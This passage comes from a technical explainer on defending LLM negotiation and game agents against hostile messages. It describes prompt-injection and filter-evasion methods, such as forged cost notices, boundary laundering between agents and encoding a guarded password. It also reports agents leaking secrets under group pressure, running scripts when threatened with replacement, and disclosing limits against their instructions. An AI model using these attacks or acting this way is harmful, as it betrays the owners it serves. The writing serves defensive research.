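*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared models with people in a negotiation where the seller's lowest acceptable price was $225,000 and the middle of the possible range was $230,000. Human buyers and sellers opened near the middle and settled there. All the language-model buyers opened at $225,000, and GPT-4.1-nano settled at $228,500. Several models playing the seller also disclosed their lowest price early, against their instructions. On a measure of how firmly a negotiator holds its position, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as the buyer, compared with 0.64 to 0.72 for humans. But GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as the seller, above the human range, so an attack that works on one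 model may fail on another.

### Conceding too much without a threat

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 paper, finds that language models over-concede, are vulnerable to anchoring and strategic pressure, and often reach inefficient outcomes even in simple games. It tests models in auctions, markets and public goods games, for which researchers can calculate Nash equilibria exactly. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The researchers compare the models' results with these equilibria to judge whether the models concede more than a rational player would, and also have them play against rational and adversarial opponents. They suggest training models through self-play and against adversarial opponents.

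A departure from equilibrium isn't always a mistake. In a typical public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally. Each player earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so the equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Yet everyone earns more when all contribute than when nobody does. A selfish agent can exploit a generous one, but generous agents playing together may earn more than the equilibrium payoff. The games against adversarial opponents therefore matter more for a game agent than the comparison with equilibrium alone.

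The sales in NegotiationArena show how large over-concession can be. The seller's cost was 40 and the buyer valued the item at 60, so a price of 50 would have split the surplus of 20 evenly. With GPT-4 as the buyer, the price averaged 41 across all the sellers. The sellers kept about 1 of the 20, although GPT-4 was told only to buy as cheaply as possible. Confusion was part of the problem, as GPT-3.5 seemed to treat selling for exactly 40 as its goal in 20 percent of its sales.

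A test of hostile messages should report an agent's payoff without them, as well as how much they reduce it. A seller with a cost of 40 that already accepts 41 can lose only 1 before it sells below cost, so threats will seem to do it almost no harm. A seller with the same cost that normally gets 70 can lose 30. A test that reports only the reduction may therefore make the weaker seller look more robust.

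*When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models realised more of the possible gain and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. But the supply-chain agents faced ordinary negotiating partners, so we can't conclude from this that capable models also resist threats.

### A direct test of threats

Smith and colleagues tested coercion directly in a scheduling task with recent models. Two personal-assistant agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. The attacking agent earns one point for its preferred slot, half a point for another slot that suits it, and nothing if the talks fail or end in an unfavourable slot. Its prompt tells it to negotiate fairly in the baseline runs, and to persuade, deceive or coerce the other agent in the rest.

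In the coercion runs, the attacker also has tools for applying pressure. Some disrupt the target's work, and others put a named person's reputation or finances at risk. The effects appear in the target's system alerts as evidence that the attacker can act on its threats. Smith and colleagues paired six attacking models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6, with three target models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. They planned 100 runs for each pair and each kind of influence. Without undue influence, attackers got their preferred slot in 2.7 percent of runs. The table gives the results with undue influence.

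| Attacker's method | Preferred slot (percent of runs) | No meeting (percent of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3 | 34.9 |
| Deception | 69.7 | 13.4 |
| Coercion | 53.5 | 44.7 |

Threats made some agents give in, but nearly half of the negotiations under threat ended without a meeting, which cancelled most of the attackers' gains. Most of these failed negotiations had Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, which tended to offer a compromise that the attacker turned down. Coercion raised the attacker's average score in nine of the eighteen pairs and lowered it in seven. Smith and colleagues limited the coercion runs to 8 turns, while the other runs could last 12, so a few more of the coercion runs might have ended in a deal with more time.

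The attackers got 0 by refusing those compromises, when an acceptable slot would have earned them 0.5. An opponent that maximises its payoff would make the threat, then take the compromise if the threat failed. Against such an opponent, an agent that stands firm and offers a fair deal would probably lose less than in these results.

Deception worked better than threats. It raised the attacker's average score by 0.28 or 0.29, depending on the method of analysis, and the score rose in fifteen of the eighteen pairs. For a seller agent, this suggests that a false deadline or an invented alternative may be more dangerous than an open threat to leave. The attack also depends on the attacker's model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never made threats, even when prompted to, and the few they made were to file a negative review or report.

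Smith and colleagues also studied two research agents that shared a forum, one of which had a hidden aim of steering the other towards unproductive work. The task tested persuasion without threats. Persuasion raised the share of runs in which the second agent changed direction by 21 percentage points on average, and by over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles. The agents were supposed to be collaborating, so a buyer may find a seller harder to steer.

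### Pressure from several players

In a negotiation with more than two players, the others can threaten to make a deal without an agent that refuses, which a single buyer can't do. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes games in which six parties negotiate a project, such as an airport, by settling five issues with 720 possible combinations of options. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum score it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the project's leader and a party with a veto over the budget. The rest can therefore leave any one of the other four parties with a bad deal, and that party may be right to make concessions to avoid this.

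Abdelnabi and colleagues normally told the agents to compromise. In some games they told one or two agents to be greedy, maximising their own score while still aiming for agreement. In others they told one agent to sabotage the talks by isolating a party, proposing deals that this party would oppose and others might support. The saboteur either chose its victim or was told which one to attack. The messages contained no special commands, and the other agents didn't know that anyone had different incentives.

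With GPT-4 in every role, 81 percent of games ended in a valid deal. That fell to 57 percent when one party was greedy, and to 27 percent when the greedy party was the project's leader. The final deal sometimes gave the greedy agent too much at the others' expense. A saboteur without a fixed victim had less influence over the others, who often repeated the majority's view and proposed deals that more parties would accept. Saboteurs did better when they attacked a particular party, especially if they shared the preferences of the leader and the party with the veto. The victim then got a lower score in the final deal.

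Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these experiments with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a valid deal.

| Players | GPT-4, original study | GPT-4o mini, replication | Qwen2.5-72B, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81 | 55 | 85 |
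| One greedy party | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Greedy project leader | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two greedy beneficiaries | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| Saboteur choosing its own victim | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur with a set victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

In several cases, agreement rose when a greedy or hostile player joined. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other players may have conceded earlier or formed broader coalitions. If so, the higher agreement rate is a sign that the pressure worked. Their other results fit this explanation. The greedy agent scored higher than it had as a compromising player, and the saboteur's chosen victim scored lower than when the saboteur had no set target. The agreement rate alone doesn't show either effect, so an evaluator has to look at each player's score.

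Each percentage in the replication comes from only 20 games, so GPT-4o mini's rise from 55 to 80 percent is a change from 11 games to 16. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also corrected an error in the original code, which had counted the leader's last valid offer when the leader failed to make a valid final one. This error inflated the success rates, so the columns for the new models are not strictly comparable with the one for GPT-4.

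A group can also put pressure on an agent simply by agreeing. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes experiments in which models tended to adopt the majority's view, though this tendency weakened in most models as the group grew. A few coordinated opponents may therefore have the strongest effect in games with few players.

A test on coding agents comes closer to group coercion, though it didn't involve a game. In 2026 the technology company AE Studio gave agents built on nine models a broken pricing service to repair and a private access token to keep secret. The agents could ask for help on a forum with 24 other AI agents. According to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, the forum's agents demanded the token and told the coding agents to run an installation script in exchange for help.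 In 181 trials, the coding agents posted the token 15 percent of the time and ran the script 24 percent of the time. In a control group with an ordinary help forum, they posted the token 2 percent of the time and never ran the script.

The control group shows that the agents didn't often leak the token by accident. It can't show how much the size of the group mattered, because an ordinary forum presumably doesn't demand secrets, and a single agent making the same demand might have done as well. AE Studio also tested a threat. When agents learnt that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34 percent ran the script, compared with 19 percent without the threat. The threat resembles an opponent in a game telling the seller that its owner will discard it if it doesn't close the deal.

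The coding agents had a reason to give in because they needed something from the group to finish their task, and a seller may be in the same position. But the models differed widely. Most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and run, while GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials. The providers' content filters cut short the trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has complete results.

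## Reading moves and offers with fixed code

A forged cost notice or a false deadline harms the seller only if its agent takes the cost or the round number from text that the buyer can write. The agent can avoid this because most of the information it needs about the sale is a few numbers, which deterministic parsing can supply without a language model. A pattern that searches for a price can't carry out an instruction to accept 45, because it can only find a price or fail to find one.

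Code can also check the model's reply before it reaches the engine. The model still chooses the seller's moves, but only from those the owner allowed in advance.

### A parser and validator for the sale

The owner starts with a small grammar, a list of the exact forms a move may take. Two forms are enough for the sale: `[offer N]`, where N is a whole number from 0 to 200, and `[accept]`. The game may also let players walk away, but the seller has no use for that move, since asking for 80 again earns at least as much as leaving. If the grammar has no form for leaving or resigning, no threat or order can make the agent do either. (A seller with another buyer waiting would need the move.)

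The code then reads the buyer's offer, and it should accept only text that exactly matches the offer format, so "I might manage 55 if you deliver it" doesn't count. A more forgiving parser that guesses what the buyer meant could be worse than none. If a buyer's message contains two prices, the seller's code might pick out 70 while the engine records 45, and the seller would accept the offer as 70 but get 45. If the engine reports the standing offer as a number, the agent should use that number, because the engine will apply it when the seller accepts.

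Like the round number, scores and the list of legal moves should come from the engine and never from the chat. This is easy when the engine puts each message's sender in a separate field, but harder when everything arrives as one block of text, because another player can imitate the engine's lines. An agent that gets one block can still protect the most important facts by reading the cost and the number of rounds from the rules at the top, before the first line from another player, and never updating them. It can work out the current round by counting its own turns.

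Finally, an action validator checks the agent's own reply, comparing the move with the grammar, the rules and any limits the owner has set. The move should have its own field, separate from the message to the buyer. Otherwise, when a seller writes "you offered [45], but I want [80]", the code may submit 45 as the seller's move, and a buyer could provoke such a quotation on purpose.

For the sale, the program could look like this:

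```
COST = 40                 # set by the owner; game text never changes it

valid(move, standing):
    if move is exactly "[accept]":
        return standing exists and standing >= COST
    if move is exactly "[offer N]", N a whole number:
        return COST <= N <= 200
    return false

fallback(round, standing, my_last_price):
    if round is the last and standing exists and standing > COST:
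        return "[accept]"
    return "[offer my_last_price]"        # 80 at the start

each turn:
    get round, standing and chat from the engine
    move = model(owner's rules, round, standing, chat)
    if not valid(move, standing):
        move = model(owner's rules, round, standing)    # no chat
    if not valid(move, standing):
        move = fallback(round, standing, my_last_price)
    submit(move)
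```

If the model believes a forged cost notice and offers 30, the validator rejects the offer, and the program calls the model again without the buyer's message. The same thing happens if the buyer persuades the model to write a poem instead of a move. The second call contains no text from the buyer, so the buyer can't make it fail on purpose. Whatever the model writes, the seller can't lose money on the sale.

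The seller can still make a bad sale, because the code submits the model's acceptance of 45 whatever the reason for it. The program prevents disclosure only because it never sends the buyer a message. An owner who wants the agent to talk could block any message containing the digits 40, but the agent could still write "forty" or give a hint.

### Designs from the MINDGAMES competition

Much of the published experience with this kind of code comes from agents that broke rules by accident. The 2025 *MINDGAMES* competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested 944 agents from 76 teams in four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 units among three battlefields. In Codenames, two teams of two guess words from one-word clues. Players can send one another free text only in the other two games, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Secret Mafia. One division was open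 to any model, and the other only to small models with public weights.

In the final stage, invalid moves occurred in 8.5 percent of Colonel Blotto games, 38.6 percent of Codenames games and 50.3 percent of Secret Mafia games. In Colonel Blotto and Secret Mafia, most of the invalid moves were replies that the engine couldn't parse, rather than well-formed moves that broke a rule.

None of the teams' descriptions mentions an opponent that tried to take over an agent, or a test against one. The closest examples are tactics within ordinary play. The team RLGaming prompted GPT-5 to build trust in the Prisoner's Dilemma and then defect, and Revac_8, the top agent in the open division of Secret Mafia, could adopt an aggressive tone to make a suspect reveal a role. The competition therefore shows which designs reduce a model's own mistakes, but we can only infer how well they would work against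 an opponent who tries to cause mistakes.

In2AI, the team that came first in both divisions for the three games other than Secret Mafia, used an action validator while training its model. The validator checked whether each reply followed the required layout, gave the move in the right format and obeyed the rules. If a reply failed, the validator ended the game and recorded the type of error, and the training penalised the step responsible. In the final stage, In2AI's small model made no invalid moves in 98 games of Colonel Blotto and lost only 4 of 69 Codenames games through an illegal clue. But the validator was part of the training system, so during matches the agent relied partly on learnt habits. A hostile message might disrupt those habits, which is a good reason to run a validator during matches too.

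One of RLGaming's Secret Mafia agents used regular expressions, patterns that code matches against text, to extract the engine's information and the players' messages. Another used code to sort the text into announcements, players' statements and vote results, and to work out who was alive and whom the agent could legally target. In RLGaming's own tests, this structured view raised the agent's win rate from 52 to 62 percent, so reading by code can help even when nobody is attacking. It also addresses a mistake from the final stage, where agents tried 45 times to protect a player who was already out of the game. *MINDGAMES* reports no test of whether RLGaming's patterns would mistake a player's imitation of an engine line for a real one.

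DeceptionNet, another Secret Mafia entry, relied least on a language model. In its basic mode, fixed code searched the chat for words on three lists, covering accusations, expressions of support and signs of sentiment, and used regular expressions to record who had mentioned whom. A small neural network used these features to estimate each player's role, then chose a vote or one of eight talk intents, which included accusing someone, defending itself, claiming a role and staying silent. A mask gave illegal moves a probability of zero, and templates turned the chosen intent into a sentence.

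If an opponent's message ordered this agent to drop its instructions and vote for Player 3, the agent would probably count it as one more accusation against Player 3, because "vote" is on the list of accusation words. An opponent's message should have roughly that much influence. An opponent who knew the lists could still fill its messages with accusing words, and an optional mode in which a small language model also extracted features from the chat would bring back some of the risk of injection.

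It's unclear how much this design weakens play. The team trained the network on only 300 synthetic examples and considered it competitive with much larger models, but it doesn't appear among the top ten in its division.

Several teams also separated private reasoning from public speech. Tungsten, which came second among the small models in Secret Mafia, found that a mafia agent often gave away its role when a single model call produced the whole reply. The team then had the model write its reasoning in a marked private block, and code sent only the public part to the other players. RLGaming similarly used a reply format with separate fields. This would stop the seller agent's cost of 40 from leaking through its reasoning, but it wouldn't help if the buyer persuaded the model to put the number in the public field.

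### When a broken reply helps the opponent

Engines need a rule for replies they can't use, and an opponent may be able to exploit that rule. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the engine counts an invalid reply as cooperation. Each pair of players is scored separately, and if both defect, each scores 1.

Suppose the agent and an opponent both intend to defect, so that each would score 1. If the opponent sends a message that makes the agent's model write something the engine can't parse, the engine plays "cooperate" for the agent. The opponent then scores 5 and the agent 0. The opponent gains 4 without persuading the agent of anything. If the agent would have cooperated anyway, the attack gains nothing, so the average gain per round for a defecting opponent is:

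gain = 4 × probability that the agent would have defected

Over the game's five rounds, the opponent's gain can reach 20 points. The agent loses only 1 point a round, but the player with the highest total wins the match, and an agent that would have stayed level with this opponent now falls 5 points further behind each round.

The rule also hides the attack. *MINDGAMES* recorded no errors in its 7,556 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma because the engine silently corrected every invalid reply. An organiser who watched only the error rate would not notice an opponent that won by making the other agent's replies invalid. The competition's logs keep the original text of invalid replies, so a researcher could search them for signs of the attack.

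Stricter rules on invalid moves can reward players for making their opponents submit them. In Secret Mafia, a player who submits two invalid votes in a row is out of the game. Two of the six players are mafia, and they win when they are at least as many as the others. If they eliminate one player during the first night and then make another submit two invalid votes in a row, they win with two mafia against two opponents. The forfeit rule is safer in Colonel Blotto, where two consecutive invalid moves lose the match, because players can't send each other text.

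An owner can avoid depending on the engine's rule for invalid replies by having the agent catch them and play its own fallback move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent could repeat what that opponent did in the previous round. An opponent that keeps defecting would then get a defection in return and score 1, however badly it confuses the model. In other games too, the fallback should not be better for the opponent than the agent's usual move.

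For the seller, repeating its last price meets this condition until the last round. In that round, the fallback in the program above accepts any offer over 40, so a buyer could break all the seller's replies until then and offer 41. But a buyer could reach the same position without an attack by refusing every price until the last round, and 41 is then better for the seller than no deal.

Organisers have fewer good options because a single default has to suit every player. They could let the player retry, as Colonel Blotto does once, or ask each entrant to submit a fallback rule with its agent. Ideally, the engine would also report how often it used the default for each player and against which opponents.

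### Validators that a model writes

Writing a grammar and a validator by hand is quick for one sale but slow for a hundred games. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemini 2.5 Flash write the code instead, because 78 percent of the model's losses in a chess competition between language models came from illegal moves.

The model wrote one function that proposed moves and another that checked whether a move was legal. The researchers ran the code in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps. Whenever the code crashed or made an illegal move, the run stopped, and the model received examples of the failures and revised the code. The search kept several versions of the code and chose which to refine based on the share of legal moves each had made. It needed 14.5 rounds of revision on average, though chess took 64.

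The method worked for all 145 games from the TextArena collection that Lou and colleagues tried. The finished code allowed no illegal moves in new test games, even though the researchers had removed the lists of legal moves that some games print. During play, the model proposed a move, the code checked it, and the model tried again if the move was illegal. With this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56 percent of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38 percent.

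The experiments did not involve hostile messages, but the approach has a security advantage because the code is finished before the match starts and no opponent can change it. STARS, a team in *MINDGAMES*, took more risk by having its model write and run code during the game, including in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model had already read the opponents' messages. An injected order could then affect the code as well as the move, so the owner would have to restrict what the code can access.

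The generated validators also use the game text to determine which moves are legal. In a game with a message channel, an opponent could insert a fake board or list of moves into that text. Lou and colleagues left out the nine TextArena games whose moves are free text or dialogue, including Mafia and Codenames, so their results don't show how the method would handle such messages.

They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete strategies that choose every move without calling a model. In 16 single-player games, these programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with its high reasoning setting, and cost almost nothing to run. They are immune to prompt injection because they contain no language model. But the researchers didn't test such programs on two-player games, where a good strategy has to anticipate the opponent.

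### Keeping hostile text away from decisions

The seller's validator accepts a sale at 45 because it checks the move only against the rules and the cost. A stronger design also checks whether the move serves the owner, using a component that does not receive the buyer's messages. Two recent defences for tool-using agents do this in different ways.

AgentVisor, a defence by Ying and colleagues, places a second language model between the agent and its tools. The second model never sees the outside text. It receives the owner's instructions, the user's request, a cleaned-up record of earlier actions and the agent's proposed action. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action follows from the user's request, and whether details such as an email's recipient match that request. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and one chance to propose something else.

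Ying and colleagues report that, averaged over their tests, attacks on agents defended by AgentVisor succeeded 0.65 percent of the time, and the defence reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by 1.45 percentage points. The most effective indirect attack succeeded 45 percent of the time against an undefended GPT-4o agent and 0.7 percent of the time with AgentVisor. The defence made tasks take about 1.4 times as long without an attack, and up to 2.3 times as long with one.

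Agents completed far more tasks when they could correct a blocked action. When AgentVisor only blocked suspicious actions, the agents completed none of their tasks under direct injection and 13 percent under indirect injection. When they were allowed one correction, they completed 86 and 67 percent, respectively. A seller agent likewise needs to make another offer after its validator stops a bad one.

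AgentVisor lets the agent's second proposal go ahead without another check. The attacks used to test it were handwritten, and the only test with attacks aimed at the defence itself used messages telling it to skip its security check, so a more inventive attacker might do better. Under the plainest indirect attack, the defence lowered the attack success rate by only about one percentage point, from 2.8 to 1.7 percent, while the share of users' tasks that the GPT-4o agent completed fell from 76 to 65 percent.

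In the sale, the second model would see the owner's instructions, the list of offers and the proposal to accept 45, but not the message that led to the proposal. It might well object to such a low price in an early round. But language models tend to concede too much in bargaining even when no one pressures them, so a numerical limit may be more reliable.

The other approach has the agent plan its actions before it reads anything untrusted. In a 2025 design called CaMeL, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second, quarantined model reads the outside text and returns values to the program, but it has no tools. Planted instructions may distort a value, but they can't add a step to the program. (Willison had proposed the underlying division between two models in 2023.)

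Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that this protection can fail when several such agents work together. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent fetches the data from a database where an attacker has planted an instruction to email everything to an outside address. A coordinating agent pastes the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it sends the email too. All three agents use CaMeL, but untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction as it passes between them, which the researchers call boundary laundering.

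The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into a plain-language instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which that model never sees. The program that runs the agents refuses any instruction containing text derived from a tool's output. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting.

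| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may not be immune, since stronger attacks that adapt to the model might still work. The low figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is probably due partly to the model's limited ability, as it completed only 28 percent of the tasks when nobody attacked it.

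CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL reduce task completion much more than AgentVisor does, though the tests differ. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, and the data then required a step the plan didn't contain.

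Multi-CaMeL covers agents that pass tasks down a hierarchy. It applies within a game agent that makes several model calls, but not directly between a buyer and a seller, who are rivals with no common user. In Revac_8, one model analysed the chat, and its analysis went into the prompt of a second model that chose what to say. If the analysis repeats an opponent's order, the second model may obey it. The second model also read the original chat, so the division wasn't a security measure. Real separation requires the first call to return only fixed fields, such as a price or a player's number, and the second call to exclude the chat.

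A seller built like CaMeL would have its privileged model write a whole bargaining strategy as a program before the first offer arrives. The program might accept any offer above 65, answer lower offers with a slowly falling price, and go lower only in the last round. No message from the buyer could make it disclose its cost or sell for 30. The buyer's offers would still determine which of the planned steps the program took. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach. In a game, though, the aim is to steer the other side, so a buyer could exploit a weak strategy without any injection, for example by offering 45 to a program that accepts 45 in round two.

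### What fixed code misses

A parser checks the form of a message, not whether it is true. If a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma sends a correctly formatted promise to cooperate, the code can record the promise but can't determine whether the player will keep it.

Fixed code also discards anything outside its grammar. This matters little when price is the only issue, but if a buyer offers to pay 75 for delivery by Friday, the seller's parser will miss the offer. The owner can extend the grammar to cover delivery dates. The six-party negotiations that Abdelnabi and colleagues studied would also fit into a short grammar, as each deal is one choice on each of five issues. But the owner has to know the issues in advance, and a grammar can't express the reasons people give for preferring an option, which often help the other side find a better deal.

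Some games consist almost entirely of talk. A vote in Secret Mafia is a single number in brackets, which is easy to parse and validate, but the agent needs the discussion to choose the number. If the program above called the model again without the chat, the model would have little to go on except the record of votes and eliminations, and an opponent might provoke an invalid reply to make this happen. DeceptionNet shows that an agent can play from word counts, but word counts lose most of what the players say, including contradictions that no word list would catch. To follow the argument, an agent needs a language model that reads the other players' messages.

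## Screening the free text that remains

An agent's owner can try to make other players' messages safer before the language model reads them. Screening means checking each message with a filter or a second model, then blocking, flagging or rewriting it. The owner can also pass a message on unchanged but mark it as untrusted.

| Method | What it catches | Added time per message | What the player model loses |
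|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Known phrases, copies of the engine's layout | Almost none | Honest messages that match a rule |
| Trained classifier | Messages that resemble known attacks | A fraction of a second | Honest messages that resemble attacks |
| Second model as judge | Attacks in new wording | One model call | Honest messages that the judge misreads |
| Rewriting or summarising | Orders and forged layouts, even if nothing recognises them as attacks | One model call | Tone, exact wording and omitted details |
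| Marking as untrusted | Orders that the model would otherwise take for its owner's | Almost none | Nothing |

### How each method fails

Pattern rules work best on layout. An honest player has little reason to type the [−1] marker of the *MINDGAMES* engine, so code can delete lines that imitate it and rarely remove honest text. Rules about wording are weaker because the opponent can rephrase. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that tries to extract secrets from a model's instructions and revises its messages over hundreds of rounds. When one phrase kept triggering a block, the attacker switched to a near-synonym and soon extracted almost everything. A defence that combined pattern rules with a model classifier failed after 39 rounds of ten messages, sooner than any other defence in their extended test.

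A trained classifier is a small model that learns from examples of attacks and harmless text, then scores each new message. The owner chooses the score above which a message counts as hostile, and even a good classifier can perform badly if this threshold is wrong. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a detector called Attention Tracker ranked practically every attack above every harmless text on one benchmark, yet it missed 69 percent of the attacks because its threshold was badly set. An owner should therefore set the threshold using messages from the game itself. Even then, a classifier may miss attacks that look unlike its training examples.

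A second language model can act as a judge and be asked, for example, whether the sender is giving the agent orders. It can recognise a newly worded attack, and the owner can explain the game's rules to it. But the opponent's message can target the judge as well as the player model. McCauley and Schulz (2025), of the security company HiddenLayer, used a simple prompt injection to get past the model judges in OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of safety tools. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, they argue that a judge of the same type as the model it protects can fail in the same way.

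Known-answer detection uses this weakness as a test. The judge receives a secret word and the untrusted text, with an instruction to repeat the word and ignore the text. If it doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably overridden the instruction. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) defeats this test with a conditional message that makes the judge repeat the word, while the player model still receives the hostile order.

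An attack can succeed even when the attacker doesn't know which model is the judge. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) attacked models that evaluate other texts. On average, 65.9 percent of attacks succeeded against one small model, and between 50.5 and 62.6 percent carried over to other models. Maloyan and Namiot recommend committees of different models. An attacker may also try to slow the judge down. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes messages that make guard models waste computation, which could force the seller to play its fallback move in a game with a time limit. The owner should limit the judge's time and treat a late or unreadable answer as a flag.

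Rewriting can work without recognising an attack. A summariser might turn the forged notice about the seller's cost into "the buyer claims that the cost is 20", which attributes the claim to the buyer again. But the summariser is also a language model that reads hostile text, and it might copy the notice as fact. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) presents a model that removes injected text before the main model reads the rest. Attacks that people designed to deceive it succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, but a stronger automated attack found messages that got past the filter by posing as a necessary step of the user's task.

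Summaries also lose important distinctions. *PromptSleuth* (2025) describes a detector that reduces text to a list of tasks and compares them with what the user wanted. The detector may treat writing an email and sending one as the same task, and it raised more false alarms with a weaker summarising model. In Secret Mafia, a summary could similarly merge "I think Player 3 is mafia" with "I know Player 3 is mafia", though only a player with secret information could know this.

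Marking a message as untrusted is the easiest option. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text. Both depend on the model to respect the boundary. In the extended test by Deep and colleagues, markers around the user's input failed after 84 rounds, and security rules on both sides of it failed after 277. The opponent may also type the closing marker, so code should remove it from incoming messages or use a random marker in each match.

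Warnings in the prompt can also weaken the agent even when they block nothing. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) found in *Gandalf the Red* that defensive instructions made a model's replies to harmless requests shorter and changed their content. A seller agent with a long warning about manipulation in its prompt might bargain worse with an honest buyer.

### The password game

Pfister and colleagues work at Lakera, the security company that made Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) built their own version, in which programs played both sides. GPT-4o-mini guarded the password. Each attacker was a short program containing a message to the guard and code that extracted the password from its reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 300 attackers in each run.

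Dharna and colleagues compared four ways of improving the attackers. The first kept attackers that were of a new kind or better than similar ones, the second looked only for new kinds, and the third only refined the current best. In the fourth, Claude received an earlier attacker but not its results. The table gives the attackers' median win rates in percent over four runs.

| Defence | New or better | New kinds only | Refining the best | No results |
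|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule on the reply | 70 | 25 | 70 | 15 |
| Model judge on the reply | 70 | 80 | 60 | 15 |
| Pattern rule on the attacker's message | 100 | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Model judge on the attacker's message | 90 | 75 | 60 | 0 |
| All four combined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern rule on incoming messages searched for the words "password" and "secret", so attackers avoided them. They got past the judge on incoming messages by disguising the request. One attacker claimed to have misheard a word and asked for help with it, and the guard replied with the password. A check on the reply stops this kind of attack, however innocent the question looks, because the password appears in the reply in plain text.

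Attackers got past the checks on the reply by asking for an encoded version of the password, such as a number for each letter, and decoding it themselves. But they asked openly for the secret, so a check on the incoming message could catch the request, which is why no attacker beat all four checks together.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that the checks on incoming messages were weaker than those on replies. The table clearly supports this for the pattern rules, but the results for the two judges are close and point in different directions. The judge on replies also received the attacker's message, so it might have done better with a different prompt. Leaving that message out makes it harder for the opponent to address the judge directly.

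The researchers then had the programs write new defenders, starting from the four single checks. Each defender had to answer harmless questions correctly, so it couldn't win by blocking everything. Within ten rounds of improvement, the new defenders stopped all 18 of the strongest attackers from the first experiment. But those attackers did not adapt to the new defences, so the result shows only that defenders can quickly be improved to stop known attacks.

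Some of the patches would ruin other games. One defender blocked any message containing the word "split", so a buyer could not offer to "split the difference". It also blocked any reply containing two neighbouring letters of the password, so a guard protecting the password "fishbone" could not write "is".

People did a little better than the programs against combined defences. In the experiment by Pfister and colleagues, one level combined a word check, a model judge and a strong prompt, and between 2.9 and 6.4 percent of the players who reached it beat it, depending on the task. The researchers also tested the same attacks against each of the three defences separately, and only 14.5 percent failed against all three. Different methods catch different attacks, so combining them blocks more, but their false alarms also accumulate.

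Deep and colleagues report a much better result for checking output. Their filter blocked any reply containing parts of the system prompt, and they recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But their scoring also looked only for the exact secrets, the guard's name and long runs of words from the prompt. A secret in code would have passed the filter without counting as a leak. (Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, and the paper recommends the company's tools.)

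### Attackers that adapt to the filter

Published filters often look strong because their developers tested them on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against attackers that adapted to them. To attack filters, they had a language model write messages and revise the best ones based on how the agent and the filter responded, for up to 800 tries. They took their cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in the material an agent reads while doing office tasks.

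The table shows the results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the median number of tries before the first success, leaving out cases where the attack never succeeded.

| Defence | Tasks completed (%) | Fixed attack succeeds (%) | Adaptive attack succeeds (%) | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
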